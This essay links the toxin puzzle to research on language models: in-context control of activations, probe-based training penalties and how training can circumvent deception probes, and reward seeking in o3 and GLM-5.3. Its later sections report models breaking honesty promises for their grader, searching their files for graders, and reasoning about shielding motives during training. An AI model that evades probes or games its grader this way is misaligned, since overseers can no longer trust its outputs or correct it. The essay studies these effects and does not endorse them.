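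His main target is the second premise. Erica is in a pub on a Tuesday and wrongly believes that its being Tuesday is a reason to drink her beer. She can still intend to drink it because it's Tuesday, which refutes the premise as it stands. But Erica *thinks* she has a reason to drink, and someone who understands the billionaire's offer doesn't think she has one. Another example, which Rudy-Hiller credits partly to Morauta, is the person who decides early to clear her mind. She is a better case for him because she makes no such mistake.

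### A phone call and a thousand dollars

Schroeder (2012), in *The Ubiquity of State-Given Reasons*, makes a more general case by looking at reasons *not* to have an intention or a belief. He identifies a reason as the right kind if you can easily follow it and following it makes your attitude more rational. He argues that the many philosophers who think only object-given reasons work like this have looked at too few examples.

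Schroeder is deciding whether to drive to Los Angeles tomorrow. The trip is worth the traffic only if his brother will be there, and his brother will call this afternoon to tell him. Suppose that seeing his brother is worth 10, sitting in traffic is worth −9, and there is an 80 percent chance that his brother will be in town. If Schroeder had to decide now, going would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 9, or −1, so he should stay home, which is worth 0. Waiting for the call is worth 0.8 × (10 − 9), or 0.8. So he should wait, and he can easily do so for that reason. The coming call is a reason against making up his mind, because he gains by leaving the question open, but it isn't a reason to drive or to stay home.

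The case is different if Schroeder is offered a thousand dollars to stay undecided, until half an hour before a lecture, about whether to give it naked. He could try to distract himself or talk to his nudist friends, but he couldn't stay undecided simply for the money. The same is true of beliefs. If your doctor has sent a suspicious spot on your skin for a biopsy, you can easily hold off concluding that it's harmless until the results arrive. But if all the evidence is already in, you can't keep an open mind just because someone pays you to.

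There can also be state-given reasons to make up your mind. Suppose Schroeder's wife has to know before the call whether she'll have the car tomorrow. She'll manage either way, so her need for an answer isn't a reason for him to drive or to stay home. But if having an answer matters enough to her, he should decide now to stay home. She'll then make plans that depend on the car, and these will give him a reason to stay home even if his brother turns out to be in town. If a stranger instead paid him a thousand dollars to decide now, he'd gain no new reason to keep to his decision, and he'd be 80 percent sure of having to reverse it that afternoon. The toxin case presents the same difficulty.

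Schroeder's explanation is that the function of an intention is to settle a question so that you can coordinate with others and think about something else. The phone call and the shared car matter because the intention would serve that function, whereas you would get the thousand dollars whether or not it did. He leaves the details of a full theory open.

One could reply that the phone call isn't a reason against deciding and only raises the standard that other reasons have to meet. Schroeder answers that we'd then need to know why a phone call raises the standard and a thousand dollars doesn't, which is the original problem again. Hieronymi might say that the call bears on a separate question, whether to decide yet. In response to a similar suggestion, Schroeder argues that some considerations about whether to decide are easy to follow and others, like the money, are not, so that question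 needs its own distinction between right and wrong kinds of reasons.

Schroeder's driver responds to a benefit of his state of mind. The coming call gives him no new reason to drive or to stay home, so this isn't a disguised side bet. The shared car is a mixed case, because his wife's plans eventually give him a reason to stay. But the benefit isn't a reward like the one the billionaire offers. Schroeder rejects the theory that people usually draw from the toxin puzzle, but he still classifies the million as the wrong kind of reason.

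### What remains in dispute

None of these philosophers describes an ordinary, well-informed person who could avoid the toxin and sees no reason to drink it, but forms the intention to drink it to get the money. The person in Gauthier's account has a reason to drink it, and the one in Mele's can't avoid drinking it.

Whether past benefits can be a reason to drink matters less to who gets paid than one might expect. Erica's real intention rests on a mistake about Tuesday, and an intention could also rest on a mistake about rationality. Someone who sincerely accepts Gauthier's theory, and expects to accept it tomorrow, could intend to drink, and so collect the million, even if Levy is right that the theory is false. But someone who doesn't already accept the theory can't adopt it for the money, as Gauthier's own remarks about belief imply.

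Philosophers also disagree about what an intention requires. Kavka asks for a reason to act, Rudy-Hiller for a possible motive, and Mele only that you aren't convinced you won't try. For most people these go together, but not for someone who sees no reason to drink the toxin and has often acted in ways she didn't expect. Kavka would say she can't intend to drink it, while Mele's condition doesn't rule it out. On Rudy-Hiller's view, it depends on whether she has also ruled out having a motive.

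The two sides are much closer on belief. Gauthier thinks you can't come to believe something by reflecting on what you'd gain. Schroeder allows state-given reasons to suspend belief but doubts there are any to believe a particular thing. His reason for the doubt is that you can always act without making up your mind about what is true.

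## Whether a model can change its internal states on request

The philosophers disagree about what an agent can do once it understands an offer. For language models, part of this question is empirical. Researchers have used a method from neuroscience to test whether a model can change what a probe reads in its activations when asked to.

### Neurofeedback in people

In neurofeedback, people watch a live measure of their own brain activity and try to change it. *Experiencing your brain* describes a typical session, in which a computer shows the strength of one kind of brain wave as a bar on a screen, and the participant gets a reward for moving the bar to a set level.

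In *Multivoxel neurofeedback selectively modulates confidence without changing perceptual performance*, Cortese, Amano and colleagues (2016) paid people to produce a brain pattern without telling them what it meant. They first scanned volunteers who judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They used the scans to fit a classifier that distinguished high confidence from low, much as one fits a probe. Ten volunteers then returned for four days of training. After each trial they saw a disc, and they knew only that they should try to enlarge it by changing their brain activity and that a bigger disc meant more money. The disc grew as their brain activity moved closer to the high-confidence pattern on two of the days, and to the low-confidence pattern on the other two.

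Confidence moved in the rewarded direction in 16 of 20 cases, which would happen by chance about six times in a thousand. The volunteers judged the dots no better or worse than before, and they couldn't tell which kind of training they had done first. The effect was modest. In the first week, high-confidence training raised ratings by about 0.4 points, and low-confidence training lowered them by less than half as much. The researchers also kept only people whose confidence the classifier could read well.

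So a payment changed how sure people were, without any new evidence. This doesn't contradict Hieronymi, because the volunteers didn't know what they were being paid for and so couldn't have reasoned from the money to the confidence. Their experience is closer to what happens to a model in training. Neurofeedback in people and animals usually takes hours or days, which is long enough for lasting changes in the connections between neurons. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, compare these to changes in a model's parameters. In their experiments the parameters stay fixed, so the model can learn only from the conversation.

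### Learning from labeled sentences

Ji-An and colleagues showed models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families up to 256 sentences about moral or immoral behavior, each labeled 0 or 1. To label a sentence, they measured how far the model's own activations for it lay along a chosen direction, then assigned a 1 if the result was high and a 0 if it was low. They then told the model to imitate one of the labels.

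When the models wrote their own sentences, their activations moved toward the label they were imitating. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, could sometimes move them beyond their usual range. The models had the most control along a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences, and more control along directions where activations vary a lot than along those where they vary little. In another version, the researchers supplied a random sentence as the model's reply, so the model couldn't change its activations by choosing the words. The activations still moved toward the label, but much less.

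The control wasn't very precise. When the target was one of the directions along which activations vary most, instructions aimed at a different direction often had more effect on it than instructions aimed at the target itself.

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) questions whether this is control at all. Suppose a model sees that sentences about helping people get a 1 and sentences about cheating them get a 0. It can write another sentence about helping people, and its activations will resemble those for the earlier ones. Any other model could do the same after reading the examples. Having researchers supply the sentence only partly solves the problem, because the model may still be planning its own sentence about helping people, and its activations may partly reflect that plan.

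Aoki and colleagues therefore removed the examples. They told four models to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and to maximize a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe for sentiment, morality or truth. Some sessions rewarded high probe readings, some rewarded low ones, and the rest gave random scores. A model that can control its activations should end up with higher readings when high readings are rewarded than when low ones are.

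They tested this at five depths in each model, and also asked the models to classify the sentence themselves, which made 120 comparisons. In 45 of them, the difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction, but it was always small. More than half of these involved sentiment. The researchers concluded that the models had no reliable control, but noted that failing this test doesn't prove a model lacks the ability.

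Forty-five is still far too many to be due to chance, even though the comparisons overlap. But the sentiment results may have a simpler explanation. If a sentence reads as slightly positive, a model rewarded for positive readings sees a series of good scores, while one rewarded for negative readings sees bad ones. Good scores might make the whole conversation more cheerful and so raise the sentiment reading further. The readings would then move apart in the expected direction without the model controlling anything.

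### Comparing a model with outside writers

*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate three possible explanations for a rise in a model's score. The conversation could show the model which sentences score well, the model could choose sentences by consulting its own activations, or it could change how it processes a sentence, regardless of who wrote it. The paper counts only the last two as control.

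They used 42 scores, which they call readouts, and made most of them hard to guess from the text. Only six came from probes for sentiment, morality and truthfulness. Another 24 measured activations along directions with no obvious meaning, and the remaining 12 measured how the activations changed from one token to the next. With so many unrelated readouts, a general change such as a more cheerful conversation is unlikely to move them all in the requested direction. They scaled each readout so that the middle score for ordinary sentences was 50 and nearly all such sentences scored within a range of 100 points.

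In each session, a model saw the score of its latest sentence and tried to make the next score as high or as low as possible. The researchers also ran matching sessions in which the scores shown to the model were random numbers. Scores can drift as a conversation gets longer, so the researchers counted only the difference between the real sessions and the random ones.

In the first experiment, five models wrote sentences freely for 20 turns. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three moved theirs by no more than a point. Each model also wrote for every other model. In those runs, the writer saw scores that came from the other model's activations, which it could not access.

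To make a fair comparison, they estimated how well each model would do for itself if it had no special access to its activations:

expected effect = m + a + b,

where m is the average effect when one model writes for another, a is how much better than average this model is as a writer, and b is how much easier than average its activations are to move. Suppose m is 6, a is 9 and b is 2. The model should then move its own score by 17 points. If it managed 25, the extra 8 would suggest that it was consulting its own activations.

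None of the five models did significantly better than expected. Gemma moved the other models' scores about as much as its own, so it was probably learning from the conversation which sentences scored well. It also showed little sign of being able to change how it processed a sentence. Its readouts barely moved when a weak writer supplied the sentences, even though Gemma still read the same instructions and scores.

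Gemma's success resembles self-manipulation, because it changed its own state indirectly, by choosing what to write. A person might do something similar by rereading old love letters to feel less lonely. If the kettle company rewarded its chatbot for a calm internal state, the chatbot might learn to fill its replies with soothing phrases, even when the customer had nothing to worry about. It wouldn't need special access to its activations. But reviewers could read those phrases, whereas they couldn't see an internal change that left the wording the same.

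### When the words stay the same

In their second experiment, Baldelli and colleagues tested for a change of that kind. They supplied the same sentence as the model's reply on each of 30 turns, so the model could change only how it processed the sentence. They tested ten models on 40 sentences and compared sessions where the goal was a high score with sessions where it was a low one.

Three models showed some control. By the last turn, the gap between the two kinds of session was 1.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and only 0.4 for Gemma-4-31B. The other seven models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. The contrast with free writing is even greater than the difference between Gemma's 24 points there and its 0.4 here, because the 24 points measured movement in one direction, while the 0.4 combines movement in both.

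The two Qwen models showed the effect within a few turns and kept it, so it is unlikely to be a fluke. The effect appeared mostly in readouts taken two-thirds of the way through the network. Readouts taken one-third of the way through hardly changed, so the average of 1.8 points understates the effect at the deeper layer. Explaining how the score worked made no difference to the Qwen models, but Gemma showed the effect on the last turn only when it had the explanation.

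Baldelli and colleagues are cautious about small effects because random scores are an imperfect comparison. Real scores for a repeated sentence tend to be similar from turn to turn, while random scores vary more, and a model might react to this differently depending on whether it is aiming for high or low scores. The researchers trust only effects that last and that remain after averaging over many readouts. The models were fairly small, with 9 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better.

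These results suggest that, as Aoki and colleagues argued, much of the apparent control in the earlier experiment probably came from the choice of words. A few models do have some direct control, but it is weak. When Baldelli and colleagues tried the same approach with safety monitors, no model learned to lower the monitors' scores as instructed.

### Thinking about aquariums

The models in these experiments had to work out from a series of numbers what to change. Telling a model what to represent is easier. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic asked Claude models to copy a sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums." He then measured how closely their activations on the copied sentence matched a vector for that word.

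Every model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to, though most still represented it a little when told not to. In the older models, the representation lasted into the final layer, just before the model chose its next token, as if the model were about to say the word. In Claude Opus 4.1, it faded before that point, so it had almost no effect on what the model wrote.

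Lindsey suspects that the models reuse a mechanism for talking about a topic. When a model is told to discuss aquariums, the word has to become more prominent in its later processing, and the same may happen when it is told to think about them, even if the word never appears in the text. He admits that his experiment, like Ji-An and colleagues', may partly detect a plan to write about the word, although he told the models to write nothing else.

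*Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera et al., 2026) repeated the test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. All could strengthen their internal representation of a concept such as bread while copying a sentence. Most could also adjust its strength when told to think about bread at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, and many could place it roughly at the beginning, middle or end of the sentence. None could confine it to a particular layer. The effect was strongest on punctuation and small words like "the," perhaps because the model needs less of its capacity to copy those correctly.

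The models were much worse at weakening a concept. When they were told not to think about bread while copying a sentence about a bus, the concept of bread in most of them only returned to the level it would have had if nobody had mentioned it. Bread was irrelevant to that task, whereas a chatbot's knowledge of the latch is useful for answering a question about the kettle, so it might be harder to suppress.

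Gemma 3 27B, the only model that Kowalski and colleagues tested on algebra, continued to represent the requested concept while it factored polynomials. The representation weakened as the problems got harder, but the model solved as many problems as it did without the request. Nobody had trained these models to control their activations. In two Olmo models, whose developers release versions from different stages of training, the ability grew during pretraining and had leveled off by the end.

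Kowalski and colleagues combined their measurements into a score from 0 to 1. The scores ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and didn't increase with model size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller and older models, scored highest, and newer models in a family often scored lower than their predecessors. Six of the models also took Baldelli and colleagues' fixed-sentence test, and the two sets of results don't match.

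| Model | Kowalski and colleagues: holding a named concept (0 to 1) | Baldelli and colleagues: gap with the sentence fixed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.456 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.402 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.249 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.175 | within 0.2 of zero |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 0.136 | 1.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | among the lowest | within 0.2 of zero |

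Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the two tests probably measure different abilities. In one, a model has to bring a familiar concept to mind, while in the other it has to learn by trial and error how to change a number whose meaning it may not know. A developer who ran only one test could misjudge what a model can do.

### Promising a reward for a thought

Lindsey also tried replacing the instruction with an incentive, telling the model it would be rewarded, or in another version punished, if it thought about aquariums. The results were very similar to those for direct instructions. When the reward or punishment depended instead on whether *the user* thought about aquariums, the difference between the two versions shrank or disappeared, so the models weren't just reacting to a pleasant word next to "aquariums."

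Thinking about aquariums is more like imagining something than forming the intention the billionaire wanted, so this differs from his offer despite the resemblance. Hieronymi accepts that people can imagine things for money. In the neurofeedback experiments, the models only had to change a score. They had no later action to decide on, so those experiments don't test the toxin puzzle either.

To test whether a model can form an intention in order to earn a reward, the kettle company would have to make its chatbot an offer that meets the conditions of the toxin puzzle. It would also need a probe that distinguishes an intention to be honest from the thought of honesty. Such a probe could be hard to build, since promising Lindsey's models a reward was enough to make them represent aquariums while they wrote about something else.

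## What a training step changes

Lindsey's models could respond to a promised reward only because the promise was in their instructions. Training adjusts a model's parameters whether or not the model is told its score, so rewarding an attitude could change a model even if no agent could deliberately respond to such a reward. The effect depends on what the adjustment acts on.

### Two ways to lower a penalty

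Suppose the company penalizes its chatbot for deceptive probe readings. The average penalty is the sum of each possible reply's probability times its penalty. If the probe reads the chatbot being trained, the chatbot's parameters affect both the probabilities and the penalties. Training can then make heavily penalized replies rarer or reduce the penalty on replies the chatbot keeps giving.

Fel and colleagues write these effects as two separate terms. If ω is the average penalty, its gradient is

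∇ω = E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ(zₜ) ∇log π(y|x) ] + E[ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ ρ′(zₜ) ∇zₜ ].

- ∇ stands for the small parameter changes that would raise a quantity fastest. Training moves the opposite way, because it is trying to lower the penalty.
- E is an average over prompts x and over the replies y that the policy π currently gives.
- Σₜ is a sum over the tokens of a reply, where t is a token's position.
- γ is a discount of at most 1. Below 1, later tokens count less.
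- zₜ is the probe's score at token t.
- ρ converts that score into a penalty, which is never negative, and ρ′ is the rate at which the penalty grows as the score rises.

In the first term, ∇log π(y|x) is the change that would make the reply y more likely. Training moves against it in proportion to the penalty, so the replies with the largest penalties lose the most probability. This is an ordinary policy gradient, which treats the probe score as a fixed number. In the second term, ∇zₜ is the change that would raise the probe's reading of a given reply. Training moves against this too, which lowers the reading for the same text.

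The second term can become zero. Libon and colleagues' penalty stops changing once a token's score falls below −1, so ρ′ is 0 for that token and the term no longer puts pressure on its reading.

A developer can also remove the second term by detaching the score, which means treating it as a fixed number when computing the gradient. Adding a probe score to the reward normally has this effect. Putting the score in the loss, as Libon and colleagues did, keeps both terms.

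The average penalty alone doesn't show which term lowered it. Suppose the chatbot denies the latch fault in half its answers, with a penalty of 0.8, and admits it in the other half, with a penalty of 0.1, for an average of 0.45. If denials fall to 40 percent of answers, the average drops to 0.38. It also drops to 0.38 if denials stay at half but the penalty for each one falls to 0.66.

### How the incentive can reverse

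The denial gets an ordinary reward of 1 because it pleases the customer, while the admission gets 0. The company subtracts twice the probe's reading from each reward.

| Answer | Reward | Reading | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | 1 | 0.8 | 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 |
| True | 0 | 0.1 | 0 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.2 |
| False, after its reading falls | 1 | 0.2 | 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6 |

At first, the true answer scores above the average of −0.4 and the false one below it, so a policy gradient makes the chatbot more truthful. If training lowers the probe's reading on the false answer to 0.2, that answer's total score rises to 0.6 and the same rule favors denial. The incentive reverses when the reading falls below 0.6, well before the probe stops reacting to denials altogether.

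A KL penalty doesn't prevent this. With the exact solution from Lambert's textbook and a β of 0.25, the best policy gives the true answer 83 percent of the time before the reading falls and 4 percent afterward. The KL penalty compares output probabilities, so it doesn't penalize a change in the activations that doesn't affect those probabilities.

In this example, concealment also has the highest possible score. A denial that reads 0 would earn a total of 1, while an admission could earn at most 0. But training may never produce such denials, because the second term is an average over the replies the chatbot gives. Lowering the reading on denials by 0.1 improves the average total by 0.1 when half the replies are denials, but by only 0.002 when one in a hundred is.

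It matters whether the chatbot learns to be honest before it learns to disguise its denials. If it quickly becomes honest, there are few denials left to disguise, which fits Nanda's hope that training will take the easier path. The remaining pressure to disguise them is small but not zero, which fits Mowshowitz's worry that it will continue. We can't tell from the formula which effect will be stronger, because that depends on how easily a particular network can change its wording or its activations.

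### Detaching the score doesn't freeze the probe's input

Without the second term, no part of the gradient directly optimizes the reading. Training would not reinforce a parameter change that only lowered the reading of a denial.

But the parameters that set the chatbot's output probabilities also produce its activations, so each update that makes admissions more likely can shift the readings as a side effect. Fel and colleagues therefore warn that detaching the score doesn't freeze the reader. Suppose the reading of a denial drifts from 0.8 to 0.55 because of these updates. A denial now scores −0.1 and an admission −0.2, so the next updates make denials more common. Byrnes similarly conceded that, in the brain, a reward can select a plan that avoids the alarm even if it can't create such a plan.

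If the chatbot writes out its reasoning before it answers, that text also affects its later activations, and so the probe's readings. Only some of its sampled reasoning will mention the bulletin. If denials have lower readings when the reasoning before them doesn't mention it, the first term reinforces reasoning that leaves the bulletin out. This would be self-manipulation, and it would require no gradient through the probe.

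Fel and colleagues note that combining the readings with a mean or a maximum instead of a sum affects how easily a policy can evade the reader. Suppose the denial is ten tokens long and each token has a reading of 0.8. If the chatbot adds thirty tokens of harmless advice about descaling, each with a reading of 0, the mean falls to 0.2 and the denial now increases the chatbot's net reward. The maximum would still be 0.8.

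Fel and colleagues use the term "circumvention" when training changes a chatbot so that the probe no longer catches it. They avoid the usual term, "obfuscation," because it suggests an intent to conceal, whereas training adjusts the model in whatever direction lowers the loss.

### Why a frozen copy amounts to a score on text

If a frozen copy does the reading, the second term is zero, because the copy's activations don't depend on the parameters that training changes. Drift also disappears. A denial that scores 0.8 at the start of training will still score 0.8 at the end in the same conversation, so the incentive to tell the truth instead of giving that particular denial lasts throughout.

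Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) rely on this argument in *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*. They trained one model to write practice problems for another, and they wanted problems that the second model would solve one to three times in eight attempts. Checking this directly takes many attempts per problem, so they fitted a probe to predict the result from the activations of a frozen copy of the problem-writing model, and used the probe's output as the reward. They point out that the model in training can't raise this reward by shifting the activations that the probe reads, because the reward depends only on the finished problem and the frozen copy. For one solver, the share of programming problems at the right difficulty rose from 10.1 to 20 percent, measured with real attempts rather than the probe's predictions.

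A model can still learn to raise a score on its text without learning the intended behavior. Wolf and colleagues found that a model trained against a single fixed probe drifted toward writing about one topic. They reduced the problem by using several probes and rewarding only the lowest score. The kettle chatbot could likewise learn wordings that score as honest on the copy, such as the vague remark about safety inspections.

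The copy's internals also can't show why the chatbot chose its words. Fel and colleagues give the example of a résumé-screening model. An outside reader can see that a résumé mentions the applicant's gender, but only the screening model's own computation shows whether its decision depended on that. Nanda wanted to use internals in training partly to distinguish between chatbots that give the same honest answer for different reasons. Using a frozen copy gives up that advantage in exchange for a reading that training can't change.

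### Selection without a goal

In all these calculations, the reward changes the chatbot even though the chatbot does nothing in order to get it. Alex Turner argued more generally in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that a system shaped by reward needn't want reward or even have a concept of it.

Turner's example, which Betley (2026) takes up in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, is a robot that collects trash. The robot might contain a pattern that amounts to "if the trash detector is active near the center of view, grab." When grabbing trash earns a reward, training strengthens this pattern. The pattern is about trash and need not include any thought about reward. Turner also compared training with evolution, which selected for leaving descendants but produced people who mostly want other things.

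*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) uses a similar point to distinguish reward hacking from reward seeking, which means working out what would earn a high reward and acting on it. In one experiment, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to spin in circles and collect points instead of finishing the race. This was reward hacking, but it couldn't have been reward seeking, because the program had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a reward-seeking model might behave as intended for the wrong reason, such as by declining to cheat on a programming task because it expects a grader to catch it.

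If selection does most of the work, developers should be able to predict the results of training without asking what a model wants. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with ideas from population genetics. It predicts how common a behavior will become from how common it was before reinforcement learning and how much advantage the reward gives it. For the reward itself, the equation is

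dR/dt = κησ,

where R is the average reward, t is training time, κη is a constant for the training recipe and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards within a group of replies to the same prompt. With the constant fitted on a single run, the equation's predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs.

In the kettle example, when the two answers are equally common and score −0.6 and −0.2, the spread, σ, is 0.2. When 99 percent of answers are true, σ is about 0.04 and learning slows to a fifth of its earlier speed. If every answer were a denial with the same score, σ would be zero, and training could not favor one answer over another, however large the penalty was. Wolf and colleagues found that a probe could classify problems accurately and still be nearly useless as a reward if it gave almost the same score to every problem the model currently wrote.

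The equation has no term for what a model believes about its reward. This is good evidence that a reward can change a model that isn't pursuing it, but it doesn't show that models never pursue reward. Training could select for thinking about the reward, as it does for other behaviors.

### An intention that selection can't reach, and one it can

The toxin puzzle also works differently under selection than it does for a person who thinks the offer over. In the earlier kettle version, the company reads the chatbot's activations when the customer says hello and gives it a reward of 4 if it intends to be honest. Suppose training then gives a reward of 5 for a denial that keeps the customer happy and 3 for an admission.

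When the customer says hello, the chatbot hasn't written anything yet, so its activations depend only on its parameters and the conversation so far. The reading of 4 is therefore the same for every reply it might give. A policy gradient compares replies to the same prompt, so the 4 cancels, and with a detached score the reward for the intention has no effect. If the score isn't detached, the second term could still change the activations directly. Whether the chatbot would then be honest depends on whether its later answer uses the changed activations.

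If the chatbot writes some private reasoning before the reading, its openings can differ. Some might include the sentence "I will tell her about any fault," and if that raises the probe's reading, training makes the sentence more common. This resembles muttering "I will drink that toxin" at Kavka's scanner. The later answer gets no help from it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives the standard rule, in which training reinforces an action in proportion to its return:

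Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ again discounts later rewards. The formula leaves out rewards from before the action. When the customer asks about faults, the reward of 4 has already been given, so training compares 5 with 3. Giving the whole conversation one total wouldn't help, because after the same opening the totals are 9 and 7, which still differ by 2.

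Training therefore favors a chatbot that vows to be honest and then denies the fault. Kavka's planner can't plan to do both, but training can reinforce the combination without a plan, as long as it occurs in some conversations. On Kavka's account, a vow that the chatbot nearly always breaks would no longer express an intention, though a probe fitted before training might still count it as one.

### Models that think about their graders

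Turner's argument shows that a model needn't aim at reward, and the boat is a clear example. Unlike the boat, a large language model has been trained on a great deal of text about how people train language models. If it can often score slightly higher by considering what the grader will reward, training will tend to strengthen that habit too.

OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026) examined a stage of o3's training that came before any safety training. During this stage, the model reasoned more and more about how someone might be scoring or monitoring it. On alignment tests, the share of transcripts in which it said it was probably being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although this stage included no alignment tasks. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because mentions of oversight also increased on a task where the reasoning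 stayed about the same length. The model sometimes searched its files for a grader.

When a model writes about its grader, that doesn't prove the thought affects its behavior. In one of these tests, the model came to talk about oversight much more, but its rate of misbehavior ended close to where it began. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether changing a model's beliefs about its grader would change its behavior.

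Researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents that described what different authorities wanted. One set of documents stated that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The researchers used training instead of the simpler method of putting the claims in the prompt because a capable model might have disbelieved the prompt or recognized a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

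A late version of o3, still without safety training, broke the promise 87 percent of the time if it had learned that it would be graded on finishing the task, and 9 percent of the time if it had learned that it would be graded on honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points between the two versions.

A second experiment makes it less likely that later versions simply absorb such documents better. It used harmless coding habits, such as a preference for double quotation marks, and averaged the results over 14 tests. As training went on, the model sided more with the grader when the grader disagreed with someone else, but its choices changed comparatively little when two other authorities disagreed. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that earlier training had taught to cheat. Its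 choices shifted toward the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning, but didn't find it. This was one person's course project, though the code and outputs are public. Together, the two results suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model seek reward but doesn't always.

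### Why some training would favor reward seeking

The variety of training tasks is one possible reason for the difference. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model from March 2026, compares habits that earn reward on one kind of task with reasoning about reward, which can help on many. Training reinforces a habit of quoting the service bulletin only when there is a bulletin to quote, but it could reinforce the thought "what would score well here?" to some degree on every task. In the model, this thought can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor.

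Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It breaks the change down into separate training pressures that researchers can measure. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward seeking. The team derived the framework mathematically and tested it on real training runs.

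This means selection comes first in both Turner's argument and the o3 results. Selection may strengthen a pattern about trash or a pattern about graders, depending on the patterns the model already has and the tasks it is given. *Puria's Shortform* (Puria, 2026) extends this to motives, arguing that a high reward makes a behavior more skillful and also reinforces the motivation that produced it over competing motivations.

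The reason behind an honest answer matters to the kettle company even though the training rule doesn't account for it. Suppose some of the chatbot's honest answers come from concern about scalded customers and others from the thought that a deception probe might be reading it. Both kinds get the same total of −0.2, so training strengthens both motives, and further training on the same questions won't separate them. Højmark and colleagues make this point about reward seeking generally. A model that correctly predicts what its grader will reward scores as well as one that shares the developer's aims, so training has nothing to penalize.

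### When the toxin puzzle returns

The last of the toxin puzzle's three conditions is that the agent knows how the reward works and sees no other reason to perform the act. A chatbot shaped only by selection doesn't meet this condition, but one that reasons about its reward might, and the puzzle would then limit what it could do to earn the reward.

The late version of o3 comes close to meeting the condition, since its beliefs about the grader clearly affected its choices. But Højmark and colleagues varied rewards for *actions*, such as finishing a task or using double quotation marks. A model can earn these rewards by acting, as you could earn five dollars in Hieronymi's bar by drinking the whiskey. The results show that some models take their supposed rewards into account, but they don't show what such a model would do if the reward were for an intention alone.

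Reward seeking also doesn't always involve deliberation. Redwood Research points out that a model can behave as though it wants reward while most of the reasoning is "cached," meaning it has become habit. A chatbot with a habit of being honest whenever a probe seems to be present wouldn't face the toxin puzzle, because it wouldn't be weighing the offer. But it would still stop being honest when the probe seemed to be gone.

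Some models also reason about the training itself. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) found examples in transcripts of ordinary tests that didn't mention training. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

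The toxin puzzle changes for such a model because being honest about the kettle may make it more honest in future, as well as affecting its score. If the model values that, it has a reason to be honest, not just to intend to be, so it can sincerely intend it. This effect of training works like the side bets that Kavka's contract ruled out. The same reasoning could protect bad motives, since a model that wanted to keep them might behave well during training so that training wouldn't change them. In Højmark and Newman's examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to believe that its developers intended the goals it was protecting.

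Explicit reasoning of this kind is still rare in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed reasoning about grading or oversight in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in sampled ChatGPT conversations, and in about 0.01 percent of sampled conversations with its internal coding agent. Both figures include only reasoning that the models wrote down. On one test, such reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of transcripts between the late stage of o3's training and its release, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped thinking about its graders or had only stopped mentioning them.

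## Whether models learn the disposition or only its appearance

Three recent experiments give some evidence on whether training with probes produces the desired disposition or only its appearance. One used probes to reward a model for retracting false claims, another used them to help label the answers that other models learned from, and the third used them to withhold rewards from models that kept reasoning after they could already give the answer. All three ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model.

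### A reward for taking back false claims

Prasad and colleagues worked with Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters. They gave it about 20,000 questions that call for long, factual answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. A typical answer contained about 65 claims that somebody could check. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, checked them by searching the web and judged about 23 percent to be false. The researchers fitted their probes to Gemini's verdicts and built a process with four stages:

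1. One probe finds the checkable claims in an answer.
2. Another estimates how likely each claim is to be false, and flags those that score 0.7 or more.
3. In a separate conversation, the model looks at a flagged claim, decides whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and writes a short passage that does so.
4. Two more probes score these passages, one for retractions and one for corrections, and the score becomes the reward.

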